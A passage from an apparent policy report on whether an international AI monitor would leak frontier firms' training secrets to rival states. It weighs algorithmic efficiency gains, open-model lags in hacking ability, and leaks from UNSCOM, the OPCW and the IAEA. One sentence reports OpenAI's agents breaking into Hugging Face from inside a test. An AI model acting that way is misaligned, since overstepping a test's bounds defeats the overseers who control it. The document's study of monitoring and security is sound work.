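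## What a leak would give a rival that it would not soon have anyway

Suppose an inspector has read a firm's training code, and engineers in a rival state have obtained the inspector's notes. The second premise is that the notes would help the rival and that it would not soon have gained the same knowledge anyway. Either part could be false. The rival may lack the chips or the people to use a method, or it may have been a few weeks away from finding the method itself.

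### Which secrets are worth most

The table ranks eight kinds of secret by their likely worth to a rival state with capable engineers and a moderate supply of chips. The order is a judgement, because the worth of a stolen method is hard to measure. The order would also be different for another thief. A terrorist group, for instance, might be able to run stolen weights but could do almost nothing with a better training algorithm.

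| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Large computing resources? | Skilled staff? | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the finished model, or retrain it for another purpose | Some to run it, many chips to serve millions of users | A few | When open models catch up, though the model can still do everything it could do before |
| Training algorithms | Train stronger models on the chips it has | Yes | Yes | When the rival finds the method, or a better one replaces it |
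| Data methods | Get more from each training run | Yes | Yes | Much like algorithms |
| Key settings | Skip some trial runs | Yes | Yes | Soon, because they suit one design and size of model |
| Elicitation methods | Get more from models it already has | No | Some | Soon, once developers build them into their products |
| Data-centre and security layouts | Plan a theft or sabotage | No | Skilled intruders | When the firm changes its defences |
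| Efficiency levels | Learn what is possible and how far behind it is | Yes, to act on it | Yes, to act on it | With each generation of models |
| Evaluation results | Learn what a model can do and where it is weak | No | Few | With each new model |

Weights come first because a thief who has them can skip the training run. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2 × N FLOP to produce one token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If training that model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount of computation would be enough to produce about 30 trillion tokens.

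But weights are a snapshot. Their holder still wouldn't know how to train the next model, whereas a better algorithm improves every model that comes after it. Over several years, a state with plenty of chips might well prefer the algorithm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote that firms protected algorithmic secrets poorly, and possibly weights too. They thought that security for algorithmic secrets was probably the more neglected of the two. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development.)

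A monitor seldom needs its own copy of a model's weights, but it does need to know about algorithms if it enforces rules on training.

A leaked description of an algorithm is worth somewhat less to a rival than to the firm that developed it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Training across ever larger clusters is difficult because bottlenecks leave chips idle, and solving this problem takes talented engineers. The need for such engineers protects a frontier firm fairly well against a small state, but much less against Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already train models close to the frontier.

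Elicitation methods need neither a new training run nor much explanation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks. An inspector could easily memorize that instruction. It is no longer worth stealing, because developers now put it into some of their reasoning models.

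The items in the lower rows can be worth more than their position suggests. A security layout that helps an intruder copy the weights is worth as much as the weights. Evaluation results matter less than the tests behind them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a good numerical test for a dangerous ability would help someone trying to build a model with that ability, because they could use it to measure their progress.

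### A method that makes training ten times as efficient

Trager and colleagues don't say how long a lead their tenfold improvement in training would represent. If g is again the factor by which efficiency improves each year, setting gᵗ equal to 10 gives the number of years that ordinary progress would need:

t = ln 10 / ln g.

If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. A leaked method that gave a rival this gain would put it about 25 months ahead of where its own progress would have taken it.

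The answer depends heavily on g. The last column of the table allows for rediscovery, which the paragraphs below it explain.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the rate comes from | Months of ordinary progress in a tenfold gain | Months gained if the rival would find the method itself after a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 51 | 12 |
| 2.5 | Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 30 | 11 |
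| 3 | Close to the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite | 25 | 11 |
| 6 | Assumed | 15 | 9 |
| 16 | Assumed | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | Assumed | 7 | 5 |

Both rates for image classifiers come from studies that Pilz and colleagues cite. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the period to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues' figure for AI in general is a tenfold fall every two years, or a factor of about 3.2 per year. The three fastest rates are assumptions, included to show how much the answer would shrink if progress were much faster.

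The measured rates cover systems with little in common, such as picture classifiers and models that write software, and some also include savings from cheaper chips. For example, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 per year, only partly because of better algorithms.

The rate also depends on whose progress it describes. Firms that follow others can copy them, so they may reduce the compute needed for an existing ability much faster than the leaders reduce it for a new one. An extreme case comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends and combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's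 updated R1 model, released three months later, scores 142.2 with an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much.

As a rate of progress, that would be almost 4,000-fold per year, which is absurd. The two firms built different models for different purposes, and neither was trying to reach a score of 142 with as few resources as possible. Estimating g from a few pairs of models risks the same mistake on a smaller scale.

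The 25-month figure also assumes that the rival would never have found the method itself. If its engineers would have found it after six months, the leak gives the rival the method six months early and no advantage after that. In general, the leak saves the rival the time it would take to rediscover the method or the time it would take to make the same gain by other means, whichever is shorter.

Nobody knows the date of a rediscovery in advance, but one can average over the possibilities. Let L be the time that ordinary progress needs for a tenfold gain, and let the rival have the same chance of finding the method each month, with an average wait of T. The expected saving is then

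T × (1 − e^(−L/T)).

With T at 12 months and L at 25, this gives a saving of about 10.5 months. The slowest and fastest rates in the table give savings of 51 and 7 months without rediscovery, but 12 and 5 months with it. The dispute over g therefore matters much less if rivals tend to find the same things within a year or so. If rediscovery takes three years on average, a threefold yearly gain leaves a saving of 18 months.

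A method that gives a tenfold improvement might well be harder to find than one that gives a small improvement, or several firms might be working on the same idea. How long a rival would need to find the method on its own will differ for each secret, and even the firm that made the discovery probably won't know.

Even a complete leak would not put the rival level with the leader. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h(i) is the number of operations that an investment of i dollars buys, and f_a gives the performance that the algorithms get from those operations. A better algorithm makes a given level of performance cheaper, which they call the access effect, and gets more performance from a given budget, which they call the performance effect. The leader benefits from the performance effect too, and it has the larger budget.

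Suppose that the leader has ten times as many chips as the rival and that their methods are equally good. This ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). When the leader finds the tenfold method, its advantage in useful computation grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. A leak returns the advantage to tenfold, because the rival gets the method but not the chips.

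That is little comfort in some cases. If performance is near a ceiling, extra computation hardly helps the leader, so the rival catches up. A model may also become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, no matter how far ahead the leader is. A rival that can suddenly do ten times as much with its chips may reach that level years early. Pilz and colleagues also warn that new abilities can appear abruptly even when performance rises smoothly.

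### How far behind the frontier open models are

A rival can get a good deal without a leak, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months, according to *Open-weight models*, its running list of research on the subject.

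The lag is hard to measure for any one model. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. But Epoch's margins of error overlap (148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini), so it isn't certain which is better.

Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of benchmarks. CAISI's include one that it keeps private. On the ECI, Interconnects finds that the gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1.

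Private benchmarks may be the better guide, since developers can't train for them. The analysis *How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be close to CAISI's eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may work less well than the originals.

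For a monitor, the average lag matters less than the lag in dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, compares models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from exercises for a technical novice to problems that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

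AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

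The institute considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

Later tests have not settled whether the gap is still closing. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of cyber capabilities. That appears longer than AISI's range for GLM-5.2, but Epoch and AISI used different tests.

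A model can match the frontier in ordinary coding and still be well behind in the abilities that worry governments. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

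An open model can do harm even if it lags behind the leading models. Epoch's researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

All these figures measure past lags, by comparing an open model with the closed model that performed equally well some months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower keeps up the same pace. Premise 2 depends on the second figure, which is a forecast.

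The figures also measure the lag between release dates. A firm may have a model for months before it sells access, and an inspector inside the firm could learn about it during that time. So the secrets a monitor might leak can be further ahead of open models than any published lag suggests.

Americans can also learn a good deal about Chinese AI from open models. The leading Chinese firms have published many of their best weights, and in April Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the ECI than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. American inspectors would gain little from a copy of Kimi, though they might gain more from seeing the chips it was trained on.

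### Papers, staff, distillation and theft

AI firms used to publish much of what a monitor would now have to keep secret. Pilz and colleagues compare OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which included details of the architecture, data and algorithms, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which included almost none. They thought that by 2023 advances in efficiency spread mainly through employees who moved between companies.

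An engineer who changes jobs brings years of experience as well as facts, and is probably more useful to the new employer than an inspector's notes. But most people who leave OpenAI for another American laboratory do nothing directly for a laboratory in Beijing. How much staff moves weaken premise 2 depends on who moves from one rival country to the other and what they knew when they left.

Academic exchange does cross that border. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. They also note that a team at Microsoft Research Asia, in China, introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that advanced the field.

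Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which requires no contact between researchers. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thinks this helps Chinese laboratories most with the expensive final step from a strong model to one near the frontier. It also credits them with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and good training methods of their own. Sequoia expects new enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop a state-backed developer. This is an investor's opinion rather than a measurement, though it fits what is known about how distillation works.

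A rival can distil only a model it can query, so it cannot distil one that hasn't been released. Distillation also copies a model's behaviour but not the method used to train it. A rival could match a frontier model four months after its release and still not know how the leader trained it, so the method would remain worth stealing. The open-model lag is therefore a poor measure of how long a training secret lasts. It shows when rivals get an equally good model, which may be well before they have an equally good way of making one.

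The remaining way for a rival to get a firm's secrets is to steal them. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to break into the leading firms for their weights. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that algorithmic secrets, and potentially weights, "can readily cross national borders". If a rival's intelligence service can already take what it wants from a firm, a leak from the monitor gives it nothing new. But successful thefts may never become public, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. A firm with good reason to think its secrets are still safe would also be right to worry about another organisation holding a copy.

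### Whether a short lead makes a leak matter less

If rivals are only a few months behind, it is as easy to argue that a leak would matter a lot as that it would hardly matter. A country that loses three months of a six-month lead has lost half of it, and will guard the rest more closely than a country that is five years ahead.

The loss from a leak is the number of months the rival gains, multiplied by what each month is worth to the leader. A short lag limits the months gained but can make each one worth more, especially if being slightly ahead brings large rewards. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law as fields where the best model might take most of the benefit. AISI gives a different reason to value each month. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses. Cutting that period from six months to four would take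 away a third of their time.

Premise 2 concerns only how many months a leak would put a rival ahead. On that point, the short lag before comparable models can be downloaded for free weakens the argument, most clearly for weights. A rival that stole the weights of a model already on sale would probably gain less than a year over waiting for a free equivalent. Training methods are different, because a rival may get an equally good model without learning how to train it. The premise is strongest for the methods used to train unreleased models.

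Rivals are a few months behind while firms keep their methods secret. If monitoring made those methods much easier to obtain, the lag would be shorter, so today's lag does not prove that the secrecy is unnecessary. We can still reasonably compare the risk of leaks from a monitor with the risk from channels that already exist. If a departing employee had already taken a method to a rival, a monitor that later leaked it to that rival would do no extra harm.

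### Safety knowledge that is also capability knowledge

Governments might try to avoid the whole problem by sharing only knowledge about safety. Bucknall and colleagues, among them Trager and two of his co-authors from 2023, examine how far that would work for research between rivals. They describe four risks:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere. A state that wanted to be the only one to benefit would object to this, even if its rival gained no more than it did.
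- It might help the rival more than the leader, which is the risk that premise 2 is about.
- It might expose other secrets. To estimate how badly an AI system could damage a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know a lot about that infrastructure.
- It might give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

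They then apply the four risks to four areas of work, and judge that cooperation is easier in two of them. One is verification research, which looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre. A method for proving how much computation a training run used probably doesn't help anyone train a better model. The other is agreeing on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for companies' safety frameworks. These protocols mostly contain what both sides already know.

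Both areas carry risk. Designing verification hardware may require detailed knowledge of the other side's chips, and inspectors who count those chips could notice how the building is protected. A state might also build a hidden flaw into a verification tool so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

They are more cautious about shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise states to avoid either. A shared computing cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Software for running tests carries less risk, and AISI already publishes some.

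The ratings are based on reasoning and examples, not on a record of past leaks. They also concern joint research rather than inspection. Two countries could develop a counting device together without trouble and then disagree about where inspectors may carry it.

In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

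Some of the most useful knowledge about AI safety is harder to separate from knowledge that makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions. A country that shared an improved version of the method would also be helping the recipient build a better product.

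Elicitation is the hardest case for a monitor, because the techniques that make its tests reliable also make other models perform better. A rival could apply leaked techniques the same day to a model it had downloaded. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still cooperate on tests for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers, and on the basic science of making tests reliable.

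## How information could leave an international body

The third premise is that some of the useful secrets a monitor learns will reach a rival. There is more historical evidence on this premise than on the first two, because foreign inspectors have visited nuclear plants and chemical factories for decades.

Trager and colleagues describe two ways information could leave the international body they propose. Staff may learn technical secrets on the job, by accident, or by breaking the rules. Someone may also copy the body's stored data, either on the premises or over a network. National regulators that work with the body would store data too, so an intruder could target them instead. The same report also mentions board members who might want to know what a rival's firms can do, and published standards, which contain some of their writers' knowledge.

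International bodies have leaked information before, but many of the known leaks helped the recipient hide something, whereas premise 3 requires a leak that helps the recipient build something.

### Staff

Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body might elect staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region. This would make the monitor more representative, but people who had read frontier firms' files would regularly go home to look for new jobs, some of them in rival states. A secrecy agreement would still bind them, though nobody could check what they told new colleagues.

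If each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 71% for a group of 50 (1 − 0.995²⁵⁰) and 14% for a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The 0.5% is a guess, and it would be too low for a spy who took the job to steal information, but giving fewer people access clearly reduces the risk.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, had a leak of this kind in May 2019. An internal engineering assessment of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online and conflicted with the organisation's published findings. Investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality.

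The Douma document dealt with gas cylinders and damage to buildings, so nobody could learn from it how to make a weapon. The two men apparently acted because they thought the organisation had got the science wrong, and that motive is more relevant to AI. A monitor of AI firms would probably recruit people with strong views about the dangers of AI, and one of them might publish a firm's secrets as a warning, without meaning to help a rival.

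States have long protected their secrets by refusing particular inspectors. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that, as a result, Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every IAEA inspection in Iraq since 1976. Iraq's secret weapons programme went undetected for a decade, which Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames on loopholes in the inspection system of the time. The inspectors' nationality may have had little to do with it, because they could visit only declared sites. But a state that can refuse inspectors to protect its secrets can also use that right to get lenient inspectors.

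Under such a rule, the United States would presumably refuse Chinese inspectors, and China would refuse American ones. The monitor would have to send inspectors from other countries, who would be less likely to have worked on a frontier model and so might miss things.

The IAEA has sometimes protected secrets by showing them only to people who already knew them. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in the winter of 2003–04, it handed over drawings of a bomb. The agency was able to have specialists from countries with nuclear weapons examine the drawings, and they learned nothing dangerous. An AI monitor couldn't easily do this, because the people who already know a firm's new training method work for that firm, and the outsiders best able to understand it work for its competitors.

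### The inspectors in Iraq

The best-known abuse of an international inspectorate was by a government that supplied it with staff. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM had few inspectors of its own. Over five years, governments lent it and the IAEA hundreds of experts, often for only a few weeks at a time.

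The Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* describes how UNSCOM received intelligence from the United States and other governments and used it to choose sites for the IAEA to visit. Inspectors on loan from these governments were therefore following up their own governments' leads, which made it hard to say whom they were working for.

Iraqi officials said early on that the UN weapons inspectors were working for the CIA. In July 1992 Iraq barred two American-led inspection teams from its agriculture ministry and accused their leaders of being agents in disguise (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The charge was easy to dismiss because Iraq had plenty to hide and an obvious reason to discredit the inspectors.

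In early 1999, however, American newspapers reported that part of the suspicion was justified. According to *The Washington Post* that March, American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment among UNSCOM's teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. Equipment hidden in the radio relays that sent pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras back to Baghdad also picked up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had been running its own listening operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was concealing its weapons.

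In this affair, Iraq lost military secrets to the United States, whose nationals were working as inspectors, but the Americans did not learn how to build anything. UNSCOM had already left Iraq by the time of the reports. It withdrew hours before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, which was meant to make their loyalties clearer.

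SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the inspections in Iraq as confrontational and does not regard them as normal inspections in the legal sense. Iraq had to accept them after its defeat, whereas China and the United States would join an AI monitor by choice and could bargain over its staff and equipment beforehand.

A Chinese official deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre would have good reason to think of UNSCOM. Any device that inspectors install to count chips or measure power use could also secretly collect other information. If the host builds the device instead, the inspectors have to worry that it gives false readings, so each side would want to take apart the other's equipment to check it.

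### Stolen records

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in The Hague. Their hire car, parked at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, had equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network from outside. The Netherlands expelled the men at once and made the affair public on 4 October. Russia said the trip had been routine.

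The Dutch said they had disrupted the operation, and they reported no theft of data. At the time, the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, so the officers were probably after an investigation that embarrassed their government and had little interest in chemical firms' recipes. But a government that will send four officers across Europe for that would surely make a greater effort to get the training code of a frontier model.

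*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents between about 2004 and 2006, and that Iranian officials had used them to prepare cover stories for the inspectors. The IAEA said in a May 2025 report that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

Iran learned from these documents what the inspectors suspected. A firm or state that wanted to cheat a body monitoring AI firms would want similar documents, such as the questions in an unpublished test for dangerous abilities. Leaking them would make the monitor less effective, but it wouldn't spread the ability to build AI systems.

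The Iranian case also shows how long a theft can stay hidden. The public did not hear of the theft for more than fifteen years, and the evidence came from files that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive in 2018. If that raid had failed, the IAEA would appear to have protected its information better than it did.

An intruder can also stay inside a network for a long time. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that hackers had broken in 70 days earlier and reached servers with personal data on more than 515,000 people. An AI monitor would be in much the same position as the Red Cross, which doesn't inspect anyone but is an international body with limited money that holds information governments might want. The monitor would also face better hacking tools than the Red Cross did. In July 2026, as described above, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging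 Face from inside a test.

The bodies that already hold AI firms' files have had them only briefly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and six METR employees got access to Anthropic's systems in October. A few months without a known breach would be very weak evidence that such files are safe. One advantage of METR's arrangement is that the team works on Anthropic's computers, since the fewer files it takes away, the less an intruder can steal from METR itself.

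A monitor can limit what an intruder could steal from it by having inspectors read training records on the firm's premises and take away only their conclusions. But it has to keep enough evidence to defend a finding when a state disputes it.

### Governing boards and member states

The monitoring body will need supervisors, who will mostly represent governments. Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI body might copy the IAEA's board, which reserves places for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology. This would give the United States and China a reason to join, but each could also use its seat to ask for details about the other's firms.

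The Security Council faced this problem in December 2002, when Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. Parts of it explained how to make the weapons. The five permanent members received the whole text, while the ten elected members had to wait for a version with the sensitive passages removed. Syria, one of the ten, objected.

That division made sense for nuclear weapons because all five permanent members already had them. It would be useless for AI, where two of the five are the main rivals and have the most to gain from each other's secrets. A board for AI would probably have to keep technical details from all its members, who would then vote on findings they could not fully check.

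A board member can release a secret by mistake, even if it has no interest in the secret. In 2006 the US government put captured Iraqi documents on a public website so that people could search them. Some contained detailed accounts of how to build an atomic bomb. The inspectors had kept such information confidential through years of work in Iraq, but the United States, a member state, had its own copies. It took the site down that November, after *The New York Times* asked about the documents.

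### Whether states learned nuclear technology from the IAEA

Trager and colleagues expect that states with weaker AI industries might try to learn others' technology through an international body, and they add that this is thought to have happened at the IAEA. If states had learned through inspections how to build weapons, this would be the best historical evidence for premise 3.

Two of the three works they cite are about reactors, materials and training that governments supply on purpose, rather than information leaving an international body. Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that countries that receive help with civilian nuclear energy become more likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Christoph Bluth and other scholars debate that thesis with him. The third work, Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors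 for Peace* (2022), is a general history of the IAEA, whose job since its foundation has been both to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to inspect it.

A physicist who learns about reactors on an IAEA fellowship may later use that knowledge in a weapons programme. This is a proliferation risk, but the fellowships are meant to teach, so they provide little evidence about whether inspectors keep the secrets entrusted to them.

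Trager and colleagues want either their proposed body or a separate one to share safe AI technology with countries that lack it. If one organisation handled both this and inspections, its teachers and inspectors could easily end up in the same offices. The IAEA's history is a reason to prefer two organisations, or at least a strict barrier between the two departments.

More detail is public about Iraq than about any other country. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) drew on interviews with Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in Iraq's weapons programme who had left the country. According to Hamza, Iraq learned mainly from open sources. In 1984 an Iraqi agent borrowed a student's identity card at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied more than 300 documents on subjects such as magnets and vacuum technology.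 In 1989 two Iraqis attended a conference on detonation in Portland, Oregon, and learned which materials to use and whom to buy them from.

In this account, the IAEA is mainly the owner of a literature database, which Iraqi scientists used along with other indexes to list documents they wanted. Hamza complained that large parts of the database were closed to developing countries. He also thought it unwise to order the documents through the agency because "you might get asked questions."

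Hamza mentioned "our sources in the IAEA" in a later newspaper article, *Inspections Are a Total Waste of Time*. He wrote that they told his delegation in 1974 that a French research reactor should cost no more than $50 million. Iraq paid more than $200 million, so the tip doesn't seem to have helped much. Hamza is also a doubtful witness, because Albright and O'Neill found inconsistencies in his interviews and he did not respond when they asked about them.

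Kay (1993), who led three IAEA inspection teams in Iraq, writes in *Iraqi Inspections* that Iraq got its centrifuge designs because it was willing to pay and someone was willing to take the money. Much of the exchange happened outside the country, which made it harder to trace.

Iraq spent billions of dollars on its nuclear programme and collected information from universities, companies and conferences around the world, but its best-documented gains did not come from what IAEA inspectors had seen in other countries. This does not rule out a leak through inspection, since a careful state would hide one.

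### What a rival can infer from a standard

A rival can read the monitor's published rules and work out what the people who wrote them must have known, so it may not need anyone to leak information.

Kay describes how Iraq learned to hide from American satellites. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq received American satellite intelligence, and Iraqi specialists could tell from the data how the satellites had obtained it. They combined this with secrets that the American Christopher Boyce had sold to the Soviet Union. Someone had also told them that analysts look for power lines, so at Tarmiya, a major uranium enrichment site, they ran 150 megawatts of power underground for 25 kilometres. American analysts who looked at pictures of Tarmiya before the Gulf War did not believe it was a major site.

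The United States had given Iraq the results and, unintentionally, some of the method. A compute threshold could reveal information in the same way. Suppose the monitor sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and everyone expects efficiency to triple each year. To keep pace, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year. If the monitor announces 10²⁴ FLOP instead, a reader can infer that somebody has become more than three times as efficient as expected. The reader still doesn't know how, but knows that a better method is worth looking for.

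The monitor could reveal less through changes to its thresholds by making them only on fixed dates and in round steps, or by explaining them in general terms. Either method would weaken the rule slightly, because for some months it would exempt models it should cover.

Rules on training methods are harder to word vaguely, because a rule that forbids a technique has to describe it well enough for firms to know what they may not do. If only one firm has discovered the technique, every other firm will learn from the prohibition that it exists. The drafts and the arguments behind them would usually contain more information than the final text, so leaked minutes could be more useful to a rival than the standard.

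How much a published text helps depends on the problem the reader is trying to solve. Iraqi engineers had trouble with sparks in their high-voltage enrichment equipment, and found the answer in old reports from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The reports described a net of conductors under the floor, and the Iraqis built one. They also took equations for an enrichment plant from a Manhattan Project book, but decided the equations were wrong and had to derive them again.

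Albright and O'Neill recommend that officials find out where a would-be weapons builder is likely to get stuck, and guard information about those problems most closely. The drafters of an AI standard could check whether each paragraph would help a rival past such a problem, but they would need to know a good deal about the rival's difficulties.

### Inspecting a centrifuge plant

The closest precedent for an AI monitor is the inspection of uranium enrichment plants, where inspectors had to enter rooms containing machines whose design could help a country build a bomb.

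Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb typically uses about 90%. A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins a uranium compound very fast. Heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, where the enriched gas from one stage feeds the next.

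A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator connects its machines differently or passes the gas through them again. An inspector outside the hall can weigh the uranium cylinders that arrive and leave, which may show that declared uranium has gone missing. But the operator could bring in undeclared uranium or enrich some uranium far beyond the permitted level, and both are much easier to detect from inside the hall.

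The owners of centrifuge technology had good reason to restrict access to it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment enterprise, in 1972. He helped translate centrifuge documents and visited the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its own enrichment plant. Khan was an industry employee, not an inspector, but he showed how much information one person with access could take.

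According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), governments and inspectorates could not agree for more than a decade on a standard way to inspect these plants. They mainly disagreed about inspectors' access to sensitive areas. In November 1980 the six countries that held the technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

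The participants considered options that differed in how far inspectors could go into the cascade halls. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors could enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times a year.

In practice the operator has about two hours after the request before the inspectors enter. That is enough time to cover up something secret but not to rebuild a cascade. The inspectors follow an agreed route and compare the pipes and valves with what they saw before. They may also measure radiation. They don't open a centrifuge or learn how its rotor works. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cloths, because a laboratory can tell from specks of uranium dust how highly the uranium was enriched.

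Limiting the number of visits costs less than one might expect. If visits fall at random, n times a year on average, and a forbidden change to the pipes stays visible for d days, then the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is

1 − e^(−nd/365).

| Visits per year | Change visible for 7 days | For 30 days | For 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% | 95% |
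| 52 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Going from monthly to weekly visits would let inspectors check the hall more than four times as often. This would triple the chance of detecting a change that lasts a week, but add only about five percentage points to the chance of detecting one that lasts three months. Occasional visits are therefore an efficient way to detect slow cheating.

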